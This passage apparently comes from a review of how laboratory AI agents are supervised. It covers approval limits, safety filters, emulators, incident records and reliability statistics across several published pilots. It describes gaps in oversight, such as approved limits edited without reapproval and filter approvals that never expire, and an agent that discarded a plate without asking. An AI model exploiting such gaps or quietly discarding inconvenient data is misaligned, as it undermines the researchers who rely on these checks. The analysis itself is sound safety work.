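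The software refused 12 calls, under 3% of the total, but this percentage understates how often it refused submissions because the total includes calls that only read or analysed data. Ten of the refused calls tried to submit a well, and the agent completed 31 injections. If each injection needed one accepted request, the software refused about one submission in four.

Most of these refusals prevented clashes and duplicates. The agent never asked for an unapproved method and never tried to exceed its budget, so the physical campaign did not test how the software enforces those limits. The refusal before the researcher had enabled the agent does show that the switch worked. The agent responded by posting its request for the researcher to review.

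With the limits in place, the researcher could leave the agent alone for long periods. In the longest, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

One weakness of the approval step was that an approved limit could still be changed. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the database without another approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change made no difference. Nobody tested the emergency stop, which blocks new submissions but lets an injection that has already started finish.

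The agent had to measure every well in the campaign, so Liu and colleagues tested its ability to choose among wells by replaying the stored data in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits. With eight or more injections, the agent found the best well in all 14 campaigns. With four, it succeeded in two of three, and with one or two it never succeeded. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. A random order is easy to beat because the plate is arranged in rows of increasing strength, and Liu and colleagues have not yet compared the agent with a sensible fixed rule.

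The limit also seems to have changed the agent's strategy. When the limit allowed enough injections for all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at the 21st injection. This happened in a single campaign and could be chance. If the pattern recurs, a generous limit set as a precaution may slow the search.

### A valid recipe for the wrong mirror

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe a command that passed every check but produced a useless result. Their machine at Zhejiang University makes X-ray mirrors by depositing alternating thin layers of ruthenium and carbon. The thickness of each pair of layers, called the period, should be 6.85 nanometres. The period determines which wavelength the mirror reflects at a given angle, so a period that is 20% too long makes that wavelength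 about 20% too long.

The agent wrote recipes for the machine, and the control software checked them before they ran. The agent's access key let it read the machine's state and run recipes, but not send commands directly to a device.

The agent calculated the deposition time for each layer by dividing its thickness by the deposition rate in the laboratory's records. Each carbon layer had to be 5.38 nanometres thick and the recorded rate was 0.0403 nanometres per second, which gave a time of 133.4 seconds. The same calculation gave 31.3 seconds for ruthenium. The arithmetic was right, the recipe passed the software's checks, and the machine completed all 30 pairs of layers without an alarm.

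The mirror's period was 8.25 nanometres. Carbon was now arriving at about 0.053 nanometres per second, roughly 30% faster than the rate in the records. A second mirror made with the same recipe was almost the same, so the result was repeatable.

Penkov and colleagues found the error by X-ray reflectivity, which measures the period from the angles at which the mirror reflects. Before making any mirrors, they had decided to accept a difference of up to 3% from the target. People entered the measurements, and the agent had no access that would have let it change them. When it received the results, it fitted a new rule,

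*d* = *r* (*t* − *t*₀)

where *d* is the thickness of a layer, *r* the deposition rate, *t* the time and *t*₀ a delay of about 6 seconds before material builds up. It then corrected the recipe twice.

| Mirror | Ruthenium time | Carbon time | Period | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31.3 s | 133.4 s | 8.25 nm | 20.5% |
| Second | 31.3 s | 133.4 s | 8.19 nm | 19.6% |
| Third | 37.3 s | 103.6 s | 6.70 nm | 2.3% |
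| Fourth | 43.3 s | 103.0 s | 6.80 nm | 0.8% |

Tighter limits would not have helped. A person had used 133 seconds of carbon for a good mirror earlier in the year, so a cautious operator might have permitted only times within 10% of that. This limit would have allowed the recipe that failed and blocked both recipes that worked.

Fixed limits are suited to protecting equipment, because an operator can list what a machine withstands before the experiment begins, and those values seldom change. Getting a valid experiment requires measuring the result. In the example, whether a recipe gave the right mirror depended on how fast carbon arrived that day, which nobody knew until they had measured a mirror.

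That measurement also has to cover the right property. All four mirrors had a ruthenium layer underneath that was only about 13 nanometres thick instead of 19.7, but the last two still passed because the pass mark applied only to the period. A similar problem could have occurred in Toronto, where some oxidants used up nearly all of the starting material but made little dye. If the researcher had approved a campaign that ranked wells by how much starting material they used up, the agent could have chosen a poor well while staying within every limit.

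A valid command can also harm a sample. The microscope schema permits a 60-second exposure for any sample, but an electron beam can destroy a delicate biological specimen well before then. At Zhejiang, the machine completed a full run without a sample because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor checks for it.

Wang and colleagues expect the agent itself to catch meaningless but permitted sequences when it looks at the results. This is optimistic, because their agent needed the operator's advice when its approach to the magnetic noise stopped working.

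### Writing correct limits

Somebody has to choose every limit, and limits on individual devices may not be enough. Suppose two laser channels feed the same beam, and each is allowed up to 60% of the power that an optical part can take. If a script turns both up fully, each channel stays within its limit, but the part receives 120% of the power it can take. The Duke filter can catch this only if the operator has also set a limit on the combined power.

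The Duke filter's approval of a script never expires, so an operator who tightens a limit must also cancel old approvals by hand, or scripts that passed under the old limit can run again. Wang and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of what happens when an agent calls a device that the operator forgot to declare. They describe the filter as blocking the call and referring it to a person, but in a later table they list undeclared channels as outside the filter's scope and say that these calls pass. A laboratory that adopts the filter should find out which account is correct before connecting an agent.

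According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the Model Hardware Standard keeps such limits, for example a robot arm's permitted speed and angles, with the device. Each laboratory therefore doesn't have to define them from scratch, but the limits still have to be correct.

In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn laboratories' existing written safety rules into limits on an agent's actions. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the model must name the two substances, list the actions to watch, such as pouring, and state the condition for blocking them. For rules from sources it had not trained on, its condition exactly matched the experts' version only 23.1% of the time.

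In simulated laboratory tasks, checks written by the trained model left an unsafe event rate of 23.8%, compared with 39.5% for checks the same model wrote before training and 34.2% for simple pattern matching. An inexact condition can still block the action it should, so the 23.1% figure understates how well the checks work. But a laboratory could not rely on limits that leave this many unsafe events, and a person would have to review each one.

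### When the simulator and the machine differ

A simulator can approve a command correctly only if it behaves like the real device. Penkov and colleagues tested their agent's instructions on an emulator, a software copy of the coating machine. The configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped, and the emulator used the same file. A recipe that opened the "argon" valve therefore worked in the emulator but would have let nitrogen into the real chamber, and no safety check could have detected it. One of the researchers noticed the mistake before any of the agent's recipes reached the machine.

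Another difference between the emulator and the real machine went undetected. At the end of a run, the recipe waited for the pressure to fall to the lowest value the gauge can show. In the emulator, this step opened the main valve fully, but on the real machine it left the valve almost closed, and a person had to release it by hand. The agent had followed its instructions, which the team had based on the emulator.

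The Duke simulator has gaps of this kind too, since it doesn't yet reproduce every advanced function of the device drivers. For the missing functions, the list of operations the filter checks may not match what the hardware does. Comparing the simulated operations with readings from the device would reveal some of these differences, but only for quantities the device reports.

### Limits that prevent recovery

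Removing a control keeps the agent from damaging the equipment with it, but the agent may need that control when something goes wrong. Cheng and colleagues at Boston College disabled a motor's voltage setting for safety, so the agent could not apply the usual fix when the motor jammed.

Stopping is not always safe either. When a fault paused a recipe on the coating machine, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined what the machine should do during a pause. An abort shut the machine down, but this took about 30 seconds, and an unanswered message to the operator could delay it.

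The coating agent could recover from some faults despite its restricted access. In five consecutive runs, the pressure controller failed to respond to its first setting and the recipe paused. Each time, the agent read the log and successfully retried the step without human help. It also investigated problems by writing short test recipes, which went through the same checks as any other recipe.

A laboratory can often limit a control instead of removing it. At Boston College, a limit slightly above the motor's usual voltage would have allowed the operator's fix. Under the Duke approach, the agent would keep the control but need a person's permission each time it used it. Neither measure would have helped the Boston College agent, because it did not suspect a jam.

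## Reports from laboratories that use these agents

Accounts from laboratories and companies that have begun using agents in their own work describe who in the laboratory steps in when a motor jams or a limit blocks an agent's next step, and what else people still do. The companies involved wrote most of these accounts, so successes are probably reported more fully than failures. But the accounts describe human work that benchmark scores don't measure.

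### Pilots of the Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic and its partners published results from the first pilots of the Model Hardware Standard, an interface that agents use to find and operate devices. Anthropic supplied the model, and the partners decided what to report.

QuEra gives the most detail. Its quantum computers control atoms with lasers, and a feedback system called a lock holds each laser at an exact frequency. After a disturbance, the laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still look locked, so whoever restores it has to check the wavelength against an absolute reference. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), this took an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and at night the expert first had to drive to the laboratory.

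QuEra's engineers had written a recovery script that, according to noze, worked 58% of the time. They then let Claude experiment on a test laser. One instance of the model proposed a change, a second wrote it into the script, a third ran the script and a fourth read the log. After hundreds of rounds, many of them overnight, the script had become a decision tree that reads the instruments first and then adjusts only the controls needed to fix the fault.

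In the final test, QuEra disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, and the new script restored the lock in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%), usually within a few seconds. QuEra traces the five failures to a single condition of the test equipment, and the script correctly did not report success in any of them. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times during the pilot without being deliberately disturbed, and the script recovered it every time. Forty-three recoveries are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence, but they are valuable evidence of how the script handles faults that nobody chose.

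This script runs without a language model, so the 99.3% measures the quality of a program that Claude wrote. An agent making each decision live could do better or worse. noze points out that in most of the pilots, the agent likewise writes ordinary code and isn't involved when it runs.

The model still has a second task, tuning the 12 linked settings that determine how steady the lock is. With the agent's settings, the laser held its lock for about 19 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost its lock about 30 times in that period. As a strong independent check, QuEra then measured the noise with an instrument that the agent could not influence. The agent's settings matched a specialist's across most of the range and removed a resonance that the specialist's settings had left.

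QuEra (2026) says in a press release that engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. They can't have approved every step in advance, since the experiments ran unattended overnight. The company also credits a laser engineer, Evgeny Ostroumov, with stopping the agent more than once from spending effort on plausible but wrong ideas. According to noze, the agent also could not diagnose hardware faults. QuEra has not yet moved the script from the test laser to its live machines.

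At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran dose-response experiments, which measure a substance's effect at a series of dilutions. Anthropic reports that the experiments went about three times faster than before. The agent coordinated a pipetting machine, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras connected to three computers that could not easily exchange data. A conventional script linking the same machines might have saved much of that time, so the speedup does not show how much the agent's decisions contributed.

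noze describes two events in this pilot that do involve decisions or safety. The first dilution series began at 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the readings were too high to give a good curve. The agent discarded the plate, started a new one at 100 and accepted the result without asking anyone. This was sensible, although an agent that may repeat an experiment until the curve fits could also discard inconvenient data.

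The researchers also induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked the run in all six cases before anything moved. But software can detect all these conditions before a run starts. The test did not include a fault that develops during the run, such as a bubble.

Bubbles were a problem in Genentech's protein test, in which Claude chose the pipetting speeds. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, and the company's automation experts considered both reasonable. It also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip. After a bubble error, however, it kept trying the same well with different settings. It could already change wells and mix less, but it did not understand what had gone wrong until staff explained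 that foam was the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved it as a reusable skill.

Other partners report better responses to physical problems, though each gives a single example and has products to sell. At Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube, and the system sent a message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, describes a case in which a robot arm reached for a rack of tubes but the slot was empty. Claude diagnosed the problem and proposed a fix, and Automata's software checked the fix and replanned the run without an operator.

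### Google's digital copy of the bench

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, a post from October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to design the next batch. Google reports that this work led to molecules that bind tightly to cancer-related proteins. The agents connect to the robots through a system called VERID, which keeps a digital copy of the bench. The copy records where every item is, what each well contains and how many clean pipette tips remain.

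*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how VERID checks a program before the robot moves. The software duplicates its current virtual copy of the laboratory, runs the agent's program on the duplicate at high speed, and checks for problems such as a lidded plate, an empty well or a collision. In one test, the agent's program called for lowering eight pipette tips into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. The tips span at least 72 millimetres, so VERID rejected the program, and the agent mixed the dye in the trough with seven tips instead.

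The workaround introduced an error that the simulation did not predict. The eighth channel, which had not mixed the dye, later delivered 28% to 47% less dye than the others and looked faulty. The agent stopped and repeated the mixing with the first channel left out, and the shortfall moved to the first channel. The eighth channel had delivered the correct amount, while the other seven tips had kept a film of dye on their inner walls, which added about 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer. An operator decided which limitations to accept, but the agent designed the test and found the cause by itself. The agents that faced a bent tip or a jammed motor had not done this. It helped that the samples were dyed water, so extra runs cost very little.

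In another test, a person had to find out why the agent's dilutions were too weak. The agent was diluting dyes in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced it only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Over 11 steps, a factor of 1.45 gives a total dilution of about 60 instead of 2,048. The agent suspected poor mixing. An operator watched a side-view video of the plate and saw that dense dye was staying at the bottom of the wells, where the robot drew its next sample. Some tips were also pressing against the bottom and getting blocked. The agent then raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed up and down, which brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

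The agent's guess was close, but it had missed the blocked tips. VERID's simulation could not have revealed the problem, because it tracks volumes and does not model how dye settles within a well.

Delley and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from earlier runs without supervision. The agents had to work out the composition of dye mixtures from camera images. Lower scores were better, and zero was perfect. One agent's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four rounds of experiments, and the agent wrote down what had gone wrong. A successor with these notes reached 58. But when the agents could plan only one round, the successor did slightly worse than its predecessor, scoring 162 against 142. With one run of each kind, the effect of the notes is hard to distinguish from chance.

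*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes Google experiments that show why controls matter. Agents designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that fold up and bind to a protein, and tested about 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds, at one to three dollars per candidate. For the protein myoglobin, the agents concentrated on a folded shape that bound strongly but also bound to other things, so the specificity of their designs fell from 75.0% to 19.1%. The agents diagnosed the problem and changed strategy, and specificity recovered to 72.4%.

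In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on Google's post, Zhang (2026) writes that the system had mistakenly identified molecules as better until the team added controls. Without those controls, the agents would probably have kept making strands that stick to almost anything. Zhang also reports that Google calls the system a research prototype, and that researchers still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

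### Human work behind the robots at Ginkgo

Ginkgo Bioworks runs an automated laboratory in Boston where robots carry out experiments overnight. In the NPR report *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Michigan Public, 2026), co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls rushing the design of an experiment to leave time for the pipetting. Shetty now spends longer on the design and leaves the pipetting to the robots. Shetty and chief executive Jason Kelly both say people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

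In Ginkgo's project with OpenAI, the 2025 model GPT-5 designed mixtures that make a protein without living cells, and robots tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698. They say human work was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials.

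Their own account lists several other contributions. After GPT-5 criticised the large differences between identical reactions in its first notebook entries, staff changed several stock solutions and tested by hand whether the ingredients dissolved and the machine dispensed them accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Partway through, they switched to a different DNA design, improved the cell extract and gave the model a paper describing the result it had to beat. These changes could have lowered the cost even if another competent designer had replaced GPT-5, so the people, the robots and the model share credit for the 40% reduction. The $422 figure also comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes.

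Ginkgo's technicians also caught at least one impossible design. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that when GPT-5 was given new ingredients, it added so many that the design called for a negative volume of water. The technicians ran the reactions at a slightly larger total volume. The design had evidently passed Smith and colleagues' software check, which was meant to reject designs the laboratory could not carry out.

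A small correction like this can affect an experiment's conclusions. Suppose a reaction should total 20 microlitres but its ingredients already add up to 22. Running it at 22 microlitres makes every ingredient about 9% less concentrated than the design specifies. Anyone who analyses the result needs to know about the change, or they will attribute the outcome to the wrong mixture.

### Night repairs and a corrected claim at the A-Lab

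The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests inorganic materials around the clock. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. In the laboratory's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

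Remote repair saves a trip to the laboratory, but somebody still has to be available to do it. It also works only for problems that stop the machines or trigger an alert, and the A-Lab's best-known failure did neither.

In 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that its laboratory had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. The robots had mixed, heated and measured the powders, but outside researchers disputed the team's interpretation of the measurements. They questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The paper later received a correction.

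The laboratory identifies its products by X-ray diffraction, but different structures can produce very similar patterns. For example, a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions can look much like one in which the same metals are mixed at random. If the random version is already known, software that considers only the regular one may wrongly report a new material. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the mistake, because it would produce the same pattern.

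Language models played a limited part in the 2023 work. Models trained on published recipes suggested how to make each material, while other algorithms analysed the X-ray patterns and revised recipes that failed. No general-purpose language model ran the laboratory, so the episode does not show how often today's agents misread data. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, and this agent could make the same kind of mistake.

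### Missing counts and definitions

These accounts describe fairly well what people do in an automated laboratory, but we can't tell from them how often people have to do it. QuEra's 700 trials are the exception, and they tested a finished script. Scientific American describes the A-Lab's night alerts but doesn't report how many there are in a month or how many runs finish without one.

A completion rate is also hard to interpret without a count of interventions. Suppose two laboratories each complete 95 of 100 overnight runs, one with no intervention and the other with a student stepping in to rescue 30 of them. Without the student, the second laboratory might have completed only 65.

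Near misses are even less visible, because they end without a failure. QuEra says its engineer corrected the agent "more than once" but doesn't say how many times. Outsiders know about the swapped gas valves at Zhejiang University, another near miss, only because the team chose to publish the case.

Accounts of the same project can also give different numbers. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 distinct mixtures over six months, but their figures for the six stages add up to 28,008. Scientific American reports more than 36,000 in two months. QuEra says the agent cut the laser's noise by a factor of five, while noze gives a factor of about ten, perhaps because they use different measures. The word "autonomous" can likewise mean that nobody touched the machine, that nobody made the scientific decisions, or that people only loaded the materials.

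### What an incident record would need

A useful record would cover every run, because a list of accidents alone isn't enough to calculate an accident rate. The table lists the main entries and the reasons for including them, drawn mostly from these laboratories.

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every run started, including stopped and discarded ones, with its length | Carnegie Mellon's agent threw away a plate and kept only the second result |
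| Versions of the model, instructions, drivers and limits | A change in any of them can change the failure rate |
| Commands, readbacks and video on one clock | Video showed Google's operator why the dilutions were wrong |
| The agent's own account of each problem, saved before anyone corrects it | Claude took bubbles for a software fault |
| Who or what detected the problem, and how long after it began | An alarm, an agent and an outside critic may find very different faults |
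| Every human action, including remote repairs and changes to a design | Ginkgo's technicians enlarged reactions that had a negative volume of water |
| The harm done, and the harm that was narrowly avoided | A wrong gas that never reaches the chamber leaves no damage to count |
| The cause, the evidence for it, and any later revision | The A-Lab's claims needed correction after publication |

Laboratories would also have to agree on what counts as an intervention. The record should separate routine work, such as refilling a bottle on schedule, from repairs, such as refilling it because the agent miscalculated.

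Much of this information already exists. VERID saves the state of the bench, the commands and the video from every run. Ginkgo passed liquid-handling errors and ingredient batch numbers to GPT-5 from the fourth stage of its project onward. Ordinary scheduling software can also count errors, according to Agilent's *VWorks Software User Guide*. VWorks lets an administrator hide minor error messages to reduce interruptions, so a laboratory would need to make sure that hidden errors are still counted.

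Automatic logs will miss some of the most important problems. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, swapped samples and unclear protocols among the problems of biological experiments. Any of these can occur without an error message. To find them, a laboratory has to run known samples and controls at regular intervals and add the results to the logs.

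Laboratories have no settled practice for reporting their use of these agents, even in a regulated industry. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded a company that makes laboratory AI, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that it is still unclear how drug developers should keep records of AI's involvement and report it when they submit experiments to regulators.

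## How much supervision an unattended experiment needs

Few laboratories publish how often people step in, so a group that wants to leave an agent alone overnight has to estimate the risk itself. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

expected loss = *q* × (1 − *c*) × *H*

Here *q* is the chance of a serious error during the run, *c* is the chance that a person or an automatic check stops it in time, and *H* is the amount of harm the error causes if nothing stops it.

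Suppose an overnight scan fails one night in 20, and each failure wastes eight hours of microscope time. Without supervision, the average loss is 24 minutes a night, which is too little to justify someone staying up for eight hours to watch. If each failure destroyed a sample that took a year to make, the average loss would be about 18 days of work a night, and watching would be worth the eight hours.

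Average performance is a poor guide when an experiment could hurt someone. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in chemistry, requires an agent to complete its work in at least a chosen share of runs and, separately, to keep the share of unsafe or invalid runs below a set limit. An agent can easily meet the first condition and fail the second.

### How errors add up over a long run

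If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 20-step procedure succeeds about 82% of the time. Xu and colleagues credit this example to Cooper, Courtney and colleagues (2025) in *Accelerating Discovery in Natural Science Laboratories with AI and Robotics*, and give it as their reason for checking each step with an instrument.

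If a check catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance of success rises to

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]*ⁿ*

The table uses *p* = 99%.

| Steps | Success without repair | Success if 90% of errors are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

Repair matters more as the run gets longer, but an agent can't repair every error it detects. If 30% of errors are irreversible, such as a spill, a check that detects 90% of all errors lets the agent repair only 63%. A run of 100 steps then succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 90% if every detected error could be repaired.

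The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is often wrong in a laboratory. Suppose a pipette is badly out of calibration on one day in 100 and perfect on all the others. Each transfer is still right 99% of the time, but a run of 100 transfers now succeeds 99% of the time instead of 37%, because the bad transfers all fall on the same days. Failed runs are rarer, but a bad day ruins every sample, and repeating the work that day would give the same wrong answer.

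In other cases the formula is too optimistic. A laboratory that tests each step separately normally starts every test with everything in order, but in a real run each step starts with whatever the previous one left behind. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes an AI-directed synthesis that made the intended product together with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. Mass spectrometry could not tell them apart, so the system treated the step as a success, continued, and ended up with a complex mixture. The result would have been useless even if every later step had worked perfectly. The laboratory fixed the problem by adding NMR spectroscopy, which can distinguish molecules with the same mass but different structures.

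Multiplying success rates therefore gives only a first estimate. It helps to list anything that many steps share, such as a calibration, a bottle of reagent or an assumption in the plan, and to check each one separately before the run.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Even a first estimate needs a failure rate, and a laboratory can get one only by testing. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *q* at which *n* clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

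(1 − *q*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The table gives exact values.

| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Testing time at one run a night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 2 nights |
| 10 | 26% | 10 nights |
| 60 | 5% | 2 months |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |

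The two unaided successes at Boston College therefore support only a success rate above about 22%.

A single failure makes the test longer, because the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the laboratory then needs roughly 470 runs to get it down to 1%. Even good agents will often fail once. An agent that fails once in 200 runs would get through 300 runs without a failure less than a quarter of the time. Restarting the count after a failure is legitimate only if the laboratory has found and fixed the cause, and is therefore testing a different system.

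Testing a single step is quicker than running the whole procedure, but showing that the procedure is reliable takes about as many steps either way. For a 100-step procedure to succeed 95% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 tries. Showing this takes about 5,800 steps without a failure. That equals 58 clean runs of the whole procedure, about the number needed to show that the whole procedure fails less than 5% of the time.

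Linked errors also weaken the tests. Suppose a laboratory does its 300 runs in ten sessions of 30, with one calibration and one bottle of reagent per session. A fault in either could spoil a whole session, so the laboratory has done only ten tests for such faults, and up to 26% of sessions could still have one. Benchmark scores also transfer poorly to new tasks, so none of these bounds holds for work the laboratory hasn't tested.

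*Safe-SDL* recommends moving a system from constant monitoring to bounded autonomy only after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. This is the right order of magnitude, but what counts as an operation matters a lot. Three hundred clean experiments are much better evidence than three hundred clean pipetting steps, which put the failure rate per step below 1% but mean that an experiment with 20 such steps could still fail 18% of the time.

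### What autonomy levels measure

Several groups have published scales of laboratory autonomy. *Safe-SDL* defines six levels, from level 0, where the AI only advises, to level 5, full autonomy, which it considers currently out of reach. The survey by Li and colleagues defines four. An L1 system assists or follows a fixed workflow, and an L2 system changes its plans in response to computed results. An L3 system also carries out physical experiments and responds to what happens in them. An L4 system would choose its own research questions, but the survey found none.

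The table places the five ways of supervising an agent on both scales. The fit is approximate, because neither source uses exactly these five.

| Supervision | *Safe-SDL* level | Survey level, for an agent that adapts its physical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 1 | L2 at most |
| A person approves listed actions | No exact match | L3, unless the list includes routine steps |
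| A person watches and can stop the run | 2 | L3 |
| A person is on call | 3 | L3 |
| A person reviews the work afterwards | 4 | L3 |

The scales give different levels because they measure different things. *Safe-SDL* grades how closely people follow the work, while the survey grades what the agent can do without asking. On the survey's scale, an agent keeps its level if people monitor it and have an emergency stop, but its level drops if it needs approval before routine physical steps. Li and colleagues put AutoLabs at L2 because a person has to verify its procedures before they run. If a laboratory assigned somebody to watch an agent that used to work alone, the agent would drop to level 2 on the *Safe-SDL* scale but stay at L3 on the survey's.

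The Medicine Maker's *AI and the Future of Bioprocess Labs* describes another scale, also from 0 to 5, with an "AI scientist" at the top level. A recent review puts most current bioprocess automation at levels 1 to 2 on this scale. Because the scales differ, a level number means little unless the scale is named.

A high autonomy level is also not evidence that an agent is reliable. The survey's formal definition requires a system to reach a level in a set share of its runs. But Li and colleagues classify real systems by the strongest behaviour in each system's published evaluation, and they rate Coscientist L3 based on a few experiments. They say clearly that autonomy and competence are different.

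The share of consequential decisions that must wait for a person, another measure from the survey, is more useful for planning a run. An agent that makes 60 such decisions and must ask about three has a rate of 5%. This rate leaves out unplanned rescues, which the survey recommends that laboratories also record.

### Whether safeguards should come before autonomy

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risks of AI scientists* that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities". An agent may follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected. Actions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in sequence. Tang, Jin and colleagues want agents to start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and take on more as they meet safety targets. For critical tools, they suggest that a committee of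 experts could approve each request.

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with self-driving cars and argues that safety must become a central concern as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. *Safe-SDL* lists accidents that have already happened in automated chemistry: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, and mix-ups that brought incompatible reagents together. It gives no counts, so we can't tell how common such accidents are. Tang and colleagues mention initial tests on chemical synthesis agents, but they argue mainly from what could go wrong, which is reasonable because nobody should wait for statistics before guarding against fires or poisonings.

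The usual objection to constant approval is that it loses most of the benefit of automation. Tang and colleagues concede that more thorough checks slow the system down, and *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* predicts resistance to limits on automation for the same reason.

Xu and colleagues timed how long their robot waited for its operator. In one run of the two-dish pouring task, the agent made a single request, for permission to take a step outside its instructions, and waited 3 minutes 20 seconds, about a tenth of the run. In the first calibration run, six requests, mostly to connect cables, took up a third of the time. The four-hour gel experiment also had six requests, and the robot waited 21 minutes. These waits include the time the operator spent helping, but the operator was already at the bench, and someone asleep at home would take much longer.

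Requiring approval for every action would also have led to far more than six requests. In the gel experiment, the agent ran its dish-handling programs 101 times. If each call had needed a 30-second approval, those calls alone would have added about 50 minutes, and someone would have had to be present for the whole experiment.

A second objection is that people get worse at checking. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, revive a point that Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. Once machines do the routine work, people are left to monitor for rare and serious failures, and they lose the skill they need to step in. Da Silva and colleagues worry most about young scientists, who may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong. *Safe-SDL* favours strong safeguards but also warns that operators who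 must follow too much data become less vigilant.

Both sources argue this point without measuring it in laboratories that use agents, but the effect could be large. If each proposed step in a 100-step procedure has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is 37% without review. A reviewer who must approve each step and catches 80% of the wrong ones raises that chance to 82%, provided the agent corrects them. If boredom lowers the catch rate to 50%, the chance is only 61%, though the laboratory pays for the same number of reviewer hours.

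People are also too slow to react to some hazards. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which takes a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Neither someone watching the experiment nor someone approving its steps can intervene once the heating has started, so the protection has to be automatic or built into the equipment.

The case for putting safeguards first is convincing for hazardous work. It supports keeping agents away from dangerous tasks and asking a person about a few dangerous actions, but not asking about every action, which would use up the reviewer's attention on harmless steps. In da Silva and colleagues' own example of good oversight, a mobile robot ran chemistry experiments continuously while researchers set its boundaries and interpreted the trends, without anyone approving each move. The safety filter that Wang and colleagues built at Duke likewise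 sends only sensitive or unclear cases to a person.

### Matching supervision to the task

No study has tested a complete rule for choosing among the five arrangements, so the rule below is inferred from evidence on its parts. It uses four factors: how dangerous the task is, whether a mistake can be undone, whether a fault would be visible, and how many runs the agent has completed without problems. The survey by Li and colleagues similarly ties risk to an agent's authority, the reversibility of its actions, the range of substances and equipment it can affect, and the consequences of an error.

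Danger to people has to be considered first, because a good test record can't make up for it. Suppose an agent has completed 300 runs of a process that could start a fire, and none has. The true rate of fires could still be 1% per run, which at 200 runs a year would mean an 87% chance of at least one fire within the year. Ruling out a rate above one fire in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 runs without a fire. No laboratory can do that many, so safety has to depend on equipment that works whatever the agent does. If that equipment can't contain the worst possible accident, the process shouldn't run unattended.

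Human approval is worth waiting for when an action is hard or impossible to undo, such as venting a chamber or using up a sample. There is little point in asking before moving a stage, because the agent can move it back in seconds.

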